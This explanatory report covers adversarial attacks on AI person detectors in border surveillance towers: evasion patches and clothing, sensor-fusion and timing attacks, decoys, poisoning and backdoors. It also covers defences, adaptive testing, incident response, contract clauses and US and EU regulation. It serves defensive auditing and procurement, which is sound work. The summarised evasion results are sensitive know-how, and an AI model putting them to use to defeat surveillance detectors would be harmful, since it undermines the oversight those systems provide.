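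The adaptive test in *DisPatch* is unconvincing. Ma and colleagues computed patches meant to fool the detector and also survive repainting. These patches were much weaker than the originals. An undefended detector scored 76 to 86 against them, compared with 50 against the originals, and the defended detector's score stayed at about 90. The researchers conclude that the two aims conflict. That may be true, but they tried only one way of combining them and didn't directly minimize the detector's score on the repainted picture.

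### What a credible adaptive test requires

The *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026) from SINTRA, a European project on port and airport surveillance, recommends white-box, black-box, transfer and adaptive tests, citing Athalye and colleagues, but gives no measured results for its own defences. It lists defensive distillation among its hardening techniques, although Carlini and Wagner defeated that method in 2017. An auditor should ask for test results even when a plan cites the right research.

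An adaptive test should meet at least these conditions:

- The testers know the whole defence and attack its final output, meaning the boxes that remain after any masking, repainting or removal of duplicates.
- They deal with blocked gradients by substituting a smooth approximation, and with randomness by averaging over many runs. They also try an attack that needs no gradients.
- The adaptive attack does at least as well as the old attack that ignored the defence. It should also succeed almost every time when the testers let it change the whole picture without limit. If it fails either check, the attack is faulty and the test says little about the defence.
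- The attacks include changes that the developer didn't use in training, such as clothing for a defence trained on patches.
- The report gives misses and false alarms on clean footage, at the same confidence threshold as the results under attack.

Testers should also combine the results of different attacks on the same pictures. Suppose one attack hides people in 20 of 100 pictures and a second hides them in 20 others. The attacks' average success rate is 20%, but the detector withstands both in only 60 pictures.

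The vendor shouldn't be the only one to choose the test attacks, because a developer who has spent a year building a defence has little reason to spend as long trying to break it. Once a computed attack has passed the software checks, the agency can try it in staged crossings with each type of camera. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that a defence against attacks on one sensor, or against one kind of garment, often fails with other sensors or garments.

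### Choosing a method for a tower

A tower that processes ten frames a second has 100 milliseconds for each frame, including the time it takes to run the detector. The processing times in the table come from research computers and would probably be longer on a tower.

| Method | Protection | Cost | Use on a tower with limited computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The best scores against attackers who know the defence, but weaker for changes unlike those in training | Longer training, and sometimes more misses of ordinary people | Good, because the finished model is no slower |
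| Fast masking (NutNet) | Strong against patches that ignore the defence, less certain against adaptive attacks | About 70 milliseconds per picture, and possible removal of real people | Possible on some frames |
| Repainting (DisPatch) | Strong against known patches, but without a convincing adaptive test | 320 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre processor | Poor for live video, better for recordings |
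| Half-picture masking (ObjectSeeker) | A guarantee against one patch, which seldom holds when the patch is on the person | 121 detector runs per picture with 30 lines in each direction | Poor, unless the tower checks very few frames |

Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker can process 25 pictures a second, but this requires eight graphics processors and further optimization. On a computer that needs 20 milliseconds for each detector run, one picture would take about 2.4 seconds.

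Adversarial training is therefore the most sensible first choice for a tower. Li and colleagues didn't test the YOLO family of fast detectors, so an agency that uses one can't assume the same benefit. The agency also needs to repeat the tests after compressing the model, since compression may weaken the protection.

The slower methods can still be useful at a command centre. If the radar picks up movement but the detector finds nobody, the tower can save a few frames at full quality and send them there for repainting or masking. DisPatch takes 320 milliseconds per frame, so it could process ten in just over three seconds, soon enough for an operator to send a patrol.

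## Using several sensors and human review to limit failures

Some attacks still work against a hardened detector, so a border network also depends on other sensors and on operators to catch the detector's mistakes. How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' outputs and on whether one event can disable both.

Suppose two sensors watch the same ground. Each misses 5% of targets and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events, and their errors are independent. If an alarm from either sensor is enough, the pair misses a target only when both sensors do, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, but false alarms rise to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If both sensors must agree, false alarms fall to 0.01² = 0.01%, but misses rise to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

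The table adds a rule that any two of three such sensors must agree. It also covers an attack that makes one sensor miss 90% of targets, and a decoy that always fools one sensor.

| Sensors needed for an alarm | Misses | False alarms | Misses when an attack blinds one sensor 90% of the time | Chance that a decoy fooling one sensor raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.99% | 4.5% | 100% |
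| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 90.5% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | 8.8% | 1.99% |

When either sensor can raise an alarm, the attacked pair misses slightly fewer targets than a single unattacked sensor. When both must agree, the attack succeeds almost completely. But the either-sensor rule is weak against decoys, so requiring two of three sensors to agree is a reasonable compromise if the agency can afford the third.

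Some towers raise an alarm only when the radar and camera agree, even though nobody chose that rule. This happens when the radar has to turn the camera towards a walker and the detector then has to find a person in the picture. For each sensor to back up the other, the camera must also search by itself, and a strong radar track must be able to raise an alarm even when the detector finds nobody.

### Failures that affect every sensor at once

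The figures above depend on independence. In general,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

Suppose a power cut disables both sensors during 3% of crossings. Each sensor still misses 5% of crossings in total, and the misses outside the power cut are independent. Together, the sensors then fail to detect 3.04% of crossings, about twelve times the 0.25% calculated earlier.

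GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), an audit of security on the Canadian border, describes several possible shared causes of sensor failure. Seven of the eight Border Patrol sectors there reported that poor cellular connections limited their use of remote imaging sensors. When the ground freezes, agents can't move buried sensors or change their batteries, so many could stop working during a long cold spell. In the Detroit sector, the availability of one type of camera fell from about 90% in 2021 to 76% in 2024 because the old cameras were wearing out and problems with the manufacturer delayed their replacements.

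Two sensors can share a mistake through their training data. If a developer copies labels from visible-light footage to the matching thermal footage, a group of people mislabeled as cattle in the first set will be mislabeled in the second. Hot weather can also weaken both cameras at once, because heat haze distorts the visible image and warm ground makes people harder to distinguish in the thermal one.

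Clocks and networks are another common weakness, because fusion software uses time stamps to decide which measurements belong together. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) attacked this step in models that combine cameras with lidar. Delaying the lidar by one frame cut the car-detection score by up to 88.5%, and delaying the camera by three frames cut a tracking score by 73%. They also ran the attack on a hardware testbed.

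An attacker needs access to the network or a connected device to do this. The effect may be smaller for a tower watching people on foot, because lidar typically scans 10 to 20 times a second and a person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves at most 15 centimetres between scans.

### Attacks on fused detectors

Many fused detectors learn from training data how much weight to give each sensor. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) notes that deceiving several sensors together is harder than deceiving one. That is plausible, but if a detector has learned to rely mostly on one sensor, an attacker may only need to deceive that one.

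Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* that two object-detection models relied more on cameras than on radar. They altered recorded road scenes in software, one sensor at a time. Strongly blurring the camera picture lowered the models' scores by about a quarter, from 0.47 to 0.35 and from 0.36 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the scores by less than 3%. The most damaging radar attack, which falsified distances, lowered them by 8% and 4%.

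The small losses under radar attack suggest that the models rely little on radar, so it probably can't make up for a blinded camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues explain that such models commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that fit. An agency can check how much its own system relies on each sensor by replaying recorded crossings with each one switched off in turn. The percentages may not apply to towers, whose ground radars differ from those in cars, and a computed attack might do more damage than these simple distortions.

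The best physical evidence comes from Zhu, Zeng and colleagues' field trial of the computed clothing. The three detectors that merge visible and thermal images missed wearers in 74% to 79% of images, compared with 61% for the separate visible detector and 64% for the thermal one. The merging detectors also missed more people in ordinary clothes. Merging gave no clear protection, although the separate detectors were of a newer design, which may explain the difference.

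If either of the separate detectors could raise an alarm and their misses were independent, the pair would miss the wearer in about 39% of images. If the same poses defeated both, the figure could reach 61%. The published rates aren't enough to determine which figure is closer to the true rate. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues also tried eight defences, including adversarial training, but the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

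Zhu, Ming and colleagues (*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, 2026) exploited the assumption that two cameras see an object in the same place. They added a computed patch to both images and shifted the object in the infrared one. The most resistant of the three detectors they tested missed the object in 57% to 66% of cases across four image collections, compared with 3% to 9% for a random patch. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate against another detector from 78% to 52%.

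The team made the shift by editing the infrared image. A person crossing the border on foot can't do that, so the result matters mainly for attackers who have gained access to the camera feed. But two cameras can also fall out of alignment without an attack, because their exposure times differ or a mount has moved, so maintenance crews should check the alignment.

Attackers can also try to create false objects. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites a 2022 attack in which false lidar signals compromised all eight driving models tested, some of which also used cameras. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false cars and pedestrians into camera and lidar recordings, and the detector accepted 342 of 400. They present this as evidence that sensor fusion fails when false data from both sensors agree. But their detector, PointPillars, normally uses only lidar,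 so the false lidar data alone may have been enough to fool it.

### How decoys use up operators and patrols

Suppose a tower registers 1,000 events a day, of which 5 are people and the rest are animals, bushes and shadows. If the software detects 95% of the people and wrongly flags 2% of the other events, the operator gets about 5 true alerts (0.95 × 5 = 4.75) and 20 false ones (0.02 × 995 = 19.9). Only about one alert in five is real, even though the software classifies about 98% of all events correctly.

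Now an attacker sends 200 decoys past the tower, and the software classifies every one as a person. The station can send out 60 patrols a day. In the last column, operators check each alert before sending a patrol, and they reject 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones.

| | Ordinary day | 200 decoys, no review | 200 decoys, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts passed to patrols | 25 | 225 | 26 |
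| Real people among them | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.3 |
| People whom patrols reach | 4.75 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

Without review, patrols reach about a quarter of the people who cross, even though the detector works as well as before. Review prevents most of this loss, but at five minutes an alert, daily review time rises from two hours to nearly 19. If all the decoys arrive within two hours, the station needs more than eight operators to keep up.

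Staff may not be available for human review. GAO reports that Border Patrol had filled only 77% of its posts for monitoring and related work on the northern border at the end of fiscal year 2024, and 57% in the Swanton sector. Officials from three sectors said understaffing at communications centres reduced their ability to watch cameras and sensors.

Human review also can't reject every decoy. A smuggling group could pay people to walk lawfully near the border, and the sensors and operators would correctly report a person each time. A patrol might have to visit before anyone knew the walker was a distraction.

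### Automation bias and fatigue

Reviewing alerts can remove only false alarms, and even that depends on whether the operator is willing to overrule the machine. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it.

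Airport screening is closer to border work. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the performance of 99 professional screeners whose software marked possible explosives in X-ray images. In some groups, the software sometimes marked a harmless area of a bag that had a knife elsewhere. Screeners in these groups found fewer knives. The difference was about 8%, which the researchers consider a substantial security risk.

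The screeners didn't follow the software blindly, however. They found at least 90% of the bombs, although the software flagged only 75%, and they rejected many of its false alarms. But Huegli and colleagues expect misleading alarms to do more harm when real targets are rarer. In the test, 24% of the bags contained a prohibited item, whereas only 0.5% of the events at the fictional tower involve people.

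Human reviewers may also contribute less when the software is better. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) measured how well people and software together distinguished dangerous bags from harmless ones. The combination did about 70% better than the software alone when the software was right 70% of the time, and 11% better when it was right 90% of the time. When the 90% version gave graded warnings instead of a simple "danger" or "safe", the combination did worse than the software alone. The experiment had only 18 students, six at each level of reliability, so the exact figures mean little.

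Warning operators that the AI can be wrong is an easy precaution. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that such warnings reduce the bias people acquire from AI.

Fatigue is a separate problem. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews research going back to 1948 in which people became less likely to notice brief targets the longer they watched. Observers may lose the ability to tell targets from background or become more reluctant to report them. Rest seems the natural remedy for the loss of ability, while regular practice with real targets might help with the reluctance.

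*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that vigilance declines during surveillance and military monitoring much as it does in laboratory tests, although some researchers argue that the artificial laboratory tasks create the decline. European rules for airport X-ray screeners require a break of at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous work, and a border agency could use this as a starting point for its own shifts.

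Frequent false alarms can also teach people to ignore real ones. According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, only 10% to 20% of clinical alarms require any intervention, and staff may come to treat them as background noise. On an ordinary day, 19% of the fictional tower's alerts are real, which is near the top of that range, but on the day of the decoys only 2% are.

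### Monitoring a network in use

Disagreement between sensors that normally agree may reveal an attack. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest watching for it between visible-light and thermal cameras. *AD²* (2026) proposes training a model to find inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames.

In the two-sensor example, the sensors disagree about 9.5% of people on an ordinary day and 86% when an attack makes one sensor miss 90% of people. But if 5 of the day's 1,000 events are people, the total number of disagreements rises only from about 20 to 24, even when the attack affects all five. Chance alone could produce that increase, so an alarm based on the daily total would be of little use.

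Reviewers have to examine disagreements between sensors and can start with the longest-lasting ones, such as a radar track that moves at walking pace for two minutes while the camera finds nobody. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) warns that consistency checks can fail if an attacker falsifies both sources. It recommends either proving that nobody has altered the sensors' output or choosing sensors that don't share the same weaknesses. Comparing radar with ships' AIS reports can fail in the same way.

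Unusual silence is another warning sign. If a tower sends 25 alerts a day at random times, the chance of none in six hours is e^(−6.25), or about 0.2%. In a network of 803 such towers, one or two would still fall silent by chance in any six-hour period. The monitoring software should therefore compare each tower with its own history for that hour and season, and with its neighbours. False alarms are useful here. If a tower suddenly stops raising alerts over the cattle that graze in front of it, someone may have changed the model or its threshold, which a routine signal that the computer is running would not reveal.

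Scheduled test crossings, run the same way as the baseline test, check the whole chain from sensor to patrol. If each of 803 towers is tested once a week and ordinarily misses 5% of crossings, about 40 towers would miss the test walker every week. Repeating the test immediately at those towers would leave about two that miss both times, if the misses are independent, and those two are worth investigating.

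A test crossing by someone in ordinary clothes can reveal a bad update or a raised threshold, but not a backdoor that responds only to a trigger those clothes lack. Some test crossings should therefore use the numbered test garments.

Airports also test their screeners by inserting recorded images of prohibited items into scans of real bags. A border agency could similarly show recorded crossings on operators' screens, provided a supervisor can stop a patrol from setting out in response. This would test the operators but not the sensors.

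The last check is to have people review footage that raised no alert. At the fictional tower, a random sample of 50 events a day would contain a missed person about once every 78 days in normal operation. If an attack hid 90% of people, the sample would contain one about every four days. Examining sensor disagreements is faster, but two sensors that miss the same person don't disagree, so the random sample is still necessary. Adding a few known crossings to the sample shows whether the reviewers are still paying attention. Older cameras may need extra storage first, since GAO reports that one older type on the northern border has no cloud-based storage.

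### Responding to a suspected attack

Suppose a rancher reports that eight people walked past a tower at 2:10 a.m., and the tower raised no alert. The agency can't yet know whether the cause was an attack, an ordinary error or a broken part. It should first save the evidence, because a restart or an update could destroy it.

To preserve the data, the agency suspends automatic deletion and copies the raw radar and camera recordings, including those from neighbouring towers. It also saves the detector's scores, the tracks, the threshold, the model file, the software logs and records of what operators and patrols did. The copies should go back at least to the last successful test crossing, in case the fault began before anyone noticed it. Investigators calculate a hash of each file and note any error in the tower's clock. If the tower processes images on site and sends only alerts, someone may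 have to collect the recordings in person.

Engineers isolate the suspect model by stopping it from spreading to other towers and keeping its recent outputs out of any training data. They store a copy where it can't connect to the live network. If an intruder may still have access, the security team also replaces passwords and signing keys. Meanwhile, operators watch the live video or patrols cover the area, because switching off the model without a replacement would create the gap in surveillance that the attacker wanted.

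To revert to a trusted version, the agency needs one with a verified signature and a provenance record showing that its training data and process differed from those of the version it replaces. The agency also needs the threshold and camera settings with which the trusted version passed its tests. Before installing it, engineers replay the 2:10 recording through both versions.

| Result of the replay | Likely explanation | Next step |
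|---|---|---|
| The trusted version finds the group and the suspect version doesn't | A faulty or poisoned update | Revert, then investigate the update |
| Neither version finds people who are clearly visible | An evasion attack, or a weakness common to both | Keep people watching and prepare a new model |
| The suspect version finds the group at the approved threshold | A changed setting, a tracker fault or a deleted alert | Restore the settings and examine account activity |
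| Nobody is visible in the recording | A missed radar cue, blocked view or sensor fault | Inspect the equipment and search other sensors' recordings |

**The agency retests the tower before relying on it again.** The replacement should find the group in the saved recording, but one success is weak evidence that it will detect the next crossing. Volunteers repeat the route in similar conditions, some in groups of eight, and testers compare the misses and false alarms with the baseline. If clothing or a carried object may have caused the miss, some volunteers wear or carry a controlled copy. The agency then returns one tower to normal service and, for a few weeks, checks footage that triggered no alert more often before installing the replacement elsewhere.

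## Setting requirements and checking that they are met

An agency can test a tower for poisoning or evasion only if the supplier hands over the model and its records and lets testers attack it. The agency needs these rights in the original contract, because it will have little leverage to demand them once hundreds of towers are standing.

### Terms for the contract

| Term | What the supplier has to do | How the agency can check |
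|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Record the source of every image, label and pretrained model, and everyone who changed them | Trace a random sample of images back to a camera and an annotator |
| Access for testers | Give the agency's chosen testers the model file, training code, defences and thresholds | Compare the file's hash with the one on the towers |
| Adaptive tests | Let testers attack the finished system with full knowledge of its defences, and correct what they find | Repeat the successful attacks, and new ones, on the corrected version |
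| Updates | Install nothing that the agency hasn't approved and signed | Compare every tower's model and settings with the approved list |
| Incident reporting | Report leaks, tampered data and unexplained misses within 24 hours, including those at other customers | Compare the supplier's reports with the agency's own logs |
| Retesting | Submit every changed model for testing before use | Look for a test record for each version in service |

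Some suppliers publicly disclose much less than the provenance term requires. In Defense One (2026), for example, GDIT described its training footage without naming any archive, camera or annotator. GDIT may keep better records privately, but a buyer needs the right to see them.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly by six government agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, offers more precise wording. It recommends a signed log that people can add to but not delete from. It also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that developers stop training if the database fails its certificate check. It suggests that buyers consider requiring a certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". A supplier who has never looked for poisoning could truthfully sign such a certificate, so a contract should also require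 the supplier to list the checks it ran and what they found.

Smith and Ingram think ordinary cyberattacks on AI components are often more practical than computed ones, so the contract also needs conventional terms on access logs, software patches and safe file formats. Its AI terms can use the definitions in the taxonomy that NIST (2025) published as a common vocabulary. Without clear definitions, a supplier could argue that a contract against "hacking" doesn't cover clothing that misleads the system.

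The update term has to define a change broadly. A new threshold or a compressed copy of the same model can alter what a tower misses, even though the supplier may not regard either as a new version. Testers should also compare each update with the version that passed the original acceptance test. If that version detected 95% of walkers and the contract let each update lose one percentage point compared with the one before, detection could fall to 85% after ten updates without a breach of contract.

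Urgent security fixes may be needed before a field test can be done. The agency can allow them after replaying recorded crossings through the new version, if the supplier agrees to either pass a full test within, say, 30 days or restore the old version.

Incident reporting is the hardest term to enforce, since the supplier may be the only one who knows something went wrong. A supplier that expects a fine for every report has a reason to stay quiet. It makes more sense to penalize late reporting or concealment heavily, and prompt reporting lightly or not at all.

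### One acceptance clause and its weaknesses

For a fictional network, a measurable clause against altered clothing could read:

The agency's testers will use the model file and threshold intended for the towers. They will stage 200 crossings in ordinary clothing and 200 in clothing with patterns computed to evade the detector, using full knowledge of it and its defences. Agents must receive a usable alarm for at least 188 of the ordinary crossings and at least 170 of the others. Over 30 nights at the same threshold, the tower must average no more than 20 false alarms a night.

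If the tower misses 12 of 200 independent crossings, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 10%. If it misses 30, we can be equally confident that the rate is below 20%. The limit on false alarms stops the supplier from passing by lowering the detection threshold so far that the tower also reports harmless objects such as bushes.

The clause can still reject towers whose true miss rate is below the 20% limit. A tower that truly misses 15% of people in the computed clothing would fail about 45% of the time by chance. To pass 95% of the time, a tower would need a true miss rate of about 11%. A larger test would reduce this problem but take more nights in the field.

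A tower can also pass the test with a serious blind spot. If 25 of the 200 altered crossings take place in fog, a tower that misses all 25 can still pass. The agency could set separate limits for the conditions it cares about most, but the test would then need enough crossings in each of those conditions.

The result also depends on the testing team's skill, because a weak pattern will make any tower look strong. The clause should therefore require the team to show that its method defeats an undefended detector of the same design, and to meet the conditions for a credible adaptive test. Each test also needs new garments, because the supplier could train the next model on the old ones.

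Even a well-run test under this clause covers only one kind of attack. It would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger was absent from the test, or a weakness to false radar cues or decoys, so each of these needs its own clause.

Finally, it may be that no supplier can pass the test. In the short-range field trials of computed clothing, detectors missed the wearer in most images. Missed images don't convert directly into missed crossings, but the results suggest that 20% is an ambitious limit. An agency could first require suppliers to take the test and report the result, then set a pass mark once it knows what the available products can do. Until then, it would know from the reported results how much it had to rely on other sensors and patrols.

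### What American rules require of the towers

CBP's published targets for its towers do not mention deception. GAO's 2026 assessment lists three key performance parameters from a November 2021 requirements document, covering detection, availability and data transmission. A tower could meet all three when nobody tries to deceive it and still miss most people wearing clothing with patterns computed to evade detection. CBP may have unpublished requirements for resistance to deception, and the detection parameter may have conditions that GAO doesn't describe.

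The programme had also operated since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets its cost, schedule and performance goals. CBP officials expected DHS to approve one by January 2026. They proposed basing it on the total number of towers and the completion date, so that they could change the types of tower as needs and funding changed. If DHS has yet to approve or revise the baseline, it could add a goal for resistance to deception. But in October 2025 the department dissolved the office that oversaw its largest purchases, and by May 2026 it had re-established at least part of that office.

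U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) sets a separate condition on funding. It provides $6.168 billion for border technology and related work, but CBP can't spend this money on towers along the south-west and northern borders unless it has tested them and accepted that they deliver autonomous capabilities. The law defines an autonomous system as one designed to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time" so that it can adjust its operation without continuous human control.

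That condition tests whether the tower can work by itself. The law sets no accuracy requirement, and the section doesn't mention poisoning, evasion or retesting after an update. If a model passes and is later changed, the section doesn't establish whether the acceptance still counts. CBP could set stricter terms, but the public can't tell whether it has. In April 2026 GDIT announced that its towers had met the condition, according to Intelligence Community News' *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*. FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* reports that CBP Commissioner Rodney Scott told lawmakers a second round of testing would follow the one that four vendors had passed.

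The geographical limit may matter even more. The condition refers only to the south-west and northern borders, so read literally, it may not apply to most of the additional towers in CBP's plan, which are for coastal and maritime areas. U.S. Congress' *Secure America Act* (2026), which became law in June, adds $3.45 billion for border technology and repeats the condition in the same words.

### Federal AI policy and guidance

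The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, requires more in the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025). The memo's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them for changes and security problems, and train their operators. The impact assessment must include procedures for reassessing a system after it is significantly modified.

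These rules could support most of the contract terms above, but they don't guarantee them. None of the minimum practices explicitly requires an adversarial test. The independent reviewer works inside the agency and counts as independent if they did not help develop the system. Agencies are "encouraged" to record the provenance of training data where practicable. An agency without access to the model may test it by submitting queries, or by giving test data to the vendor and receiving the results. Neither method allows a white-box attack, and in the second the vendor runs the test itself.

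The memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would seriously impede critical operations.

All of this also depends on whether DHS classifies a tower as high-impact. According to Just Security, DHS read the phrase "a principal basis" narrowly under the previous rules and often seemed to treat human review as enough to keep a tool out of the stricter category. The article's example is a CBP system that distinguishes people, animals and vehicles at the border. That reasoning is hard to defend under the current memo, which explicitly allows a high-impact classification whether or not a human oversees the decision. If an alert determines where a patrol goes, and a missed alert means nobody goes, there is a strong case that the detector is a principal basis for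 the agency's action.

DHS often uses this discretion. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that DHS determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that in July, CBP moved a mobile identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason and deleted its risk-management entries. An auditor should therefore save a copy of the tower entry each time DHS publishes an inventory.

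DHS also has its own AI policies. *Partner AI Publications*, a list from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes a policy statement that directs every part of DHS to establish rules for buying and using AI. It also lists a DHS study of adversarial AI, intended to help the department develop a "risk-informed approach" to these threats. The study can inform requirements for suppliers but doesn't impose any. CBP's September 2025 directive, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting*, covers risk assessment, reporting and high-impact decisions.

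The joint guidance on data security addresses poisoning most directly, but it is advisory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies to review the guidance. The guidance advises verifying a model again whenever it takes in new data or user feedback, which would be a good contract term for a surveillance tower that learns from its operators.

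The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on that remedy. It associates gradual changes in performance with natural drift and abrupt ones with an attack. However, an attack that slowly trains a tower to ignore a type of scene would look like drift, and it would not trigger an investigation under a contract that requires one only after a sudden drop.

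According to MeriTalk, OMB has also told the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to plan public guides for buying AI and to build a shared repository of tools. CBP could contribute its acceptance clauses, with the sensitive numbers removed, so other agencies don't have to write their own.

The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* proposed a stricter alternative years ago, under which companies would have to meet security standards against AI attacks before they could sell AI to the government. It used the payment-card industry's security rules as a model. Agencies would then not each have to negotiate alone, but suppliers might design their products to pass the standard test and ignore attacks the test doesn't cover.

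### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly requires suppliers, where appropriate, to take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to make a model err. Suppliers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If a system keeps learning in use, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its later operation. This rule could apply to a surveillance tower whose model is retrained on operators' decisions.

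Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't prescribe an adaptive test. A buyer still needs an acceptance clause that defines "appropriate" as a number.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people. A surveillance tower used to detect people on foot seems to fall within this category. Software that looks only for boats or vehicles may not, because the category concerns people. The list also covers polygraphs, assessments of the risk a traveller poses, and tools that help officials decide visa or asylum applications.

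A passport gate that only compares a traveller with a passport photograph may escape Article 15. The border category excludes the verification of travel documents, and the biometric category excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. This gap is surprising because face morphs are among the few attacks in this field with confirmed cases at real borders. A gate that also searches a watch list could be treated differently.

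The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ordinary border control doesn't automatically qualify for this exemption, and a tower that serves both border guards and the army isn't exclusively military. A supplier can also argue that a system on the list performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but it has to document that judgement. Suppliers of border systems generally assess their own compliance without an outside body, so a buyer who wants an independent test has to ask for one. Suppliers register these systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

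The original AI Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as border control. A buyer should check the current consolidated text before putting either date in a contract. The original Act also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, and set a deadline of the end of 2030 for components of the EU's large migration and border databases. An agency can require the same protections earlier by writing them into its next purchase contract.

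### The case for secrecy and the case for scrutiny

Border agencies have a good reason to keep some test results secret. If smugglers learned that a certain tower misses 40% of groups in fog, they would know where and when to cross. The agency couldn't correct the fault quickly, because it would have to retrain and test the model, then install it across hundreds of towers. Keeping the model secret also helps somewhat, since the thermal clothing designed to evade one detector worked less often against others.

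Security researchers can reply that those remaining successes show how little an agency should rely on secrecy. A hostile state may steal the model, and a dishonest supplier already has it, so secrecy mostly keeps out the people who would report a fault. Their argument is supported by the fact that outside teams broke one published defence after another. An agency that lets only its supplier attack the system is likely to have the same false confidence.

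Researchers may have reason to delay publishing some successful attacks. An ordinary software bug often has a specific patch, but nobody may know how to stop a garment with a pattern computed to fool a detector without making the detector work worse for everyone else. Publication can therefore leave a surveillance tower exposed for much longer than it would a web browser.

Civil-liberties groups object to more than technical faults. The Intercept (2025) reports that DHS warned in 2014 that tower cameras could film people entering a doctor's office or attending a political rally, and that GAO later found the tower programme failed six out of six privacy policies. In a review of monitoring technology used by DHS law enforcement, GAO found no requirement to seek advice on bias from the department's civil rights office.

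People who live near the towers have a personal stake in this. *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a demonstration at a Border Patrol station in Marfa, Texas, 60 miles from the Rio Grande, in which an agent panned a camera across the reporter's house. For an art project, Dylan Anthony Gonzales stood near towers and then used freedom-of-information law to request the images they had taken of him. Residents should have an easier way to find out what public cameras record.

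Outside scrutiny has also turned up evidence that the government did not produce, such as the count of deaths within range of the towers. That count relied on a map EFF compiled from public records, open sources and field visits. If the agency alone decides what is too sensitive to publish, it can hide embarrassing failures as easily as weaknesses that would help smugglers.

Some critics would reject the aim of making these towers harder to deceive. The Belfer Center's report, which strongly favours defending AI systems, acknowledges that people under oppressive governments may use the same attacks to protect themselves. A better detector also tracks lawful residents more reliably. Adversarial testing can't settle whether a tower should watch a particular town, so an agency shouldn't present a good test result as an answer to these critics.

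The agencies' argument for withholding information is strongest for details that would help someone defeat a system now in use, such as patterns, thresholds and the weak spots of individual towers. It is much weaker for overall miss rates, the names of the testers or that a tower failed and went back for repair. A smuggler gains little from learning that towers miss 12% of walkers across a whole region, but Congress and the public need that figure to judge whether the programme works.

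### Testing in confidence and publishing safely

An agency can give outside testers full access to a model without letting it leave the premises. The testers bring their methods to a secure laboratory, work on isolated computers and leave behind the model, the attack files and any clothing made for the tests. The agency selects and pays them, so a supplier can't choose a friendly team. Researchers without clearance can attack a substitute model trained on public images. This is less realistic, but it may reveal a weakness that the cleared team can test for on the real system.

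The contract with the testers should set the terms for publishing the results before anyone knows what they are. It can list the details the testers must withhold and give the agency a fixed period, such as 90 days, to correct a fault before publication. The agency could extend that period if the towers were still vulnerable, but an inspector general or another outside official should have to approve each extension, because the agency could otherwise delay publication indefinitely.

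An agency can use a hash to show that nobody changed the rules of a test after seeing the result. Before the test, it writes the routes, attacks and pass marks in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the hash of the whole file. The random number prevents outsiders from discovering the plan by hashing likely guesses and comparing them with the published hash. After the test, an authorised auditor opens the file, recalculates the hash and confirms that it matches. This keeps the routes secret from the public while preventing the agency from secretly raising the number of misses allowed from, say, 30 to 50.

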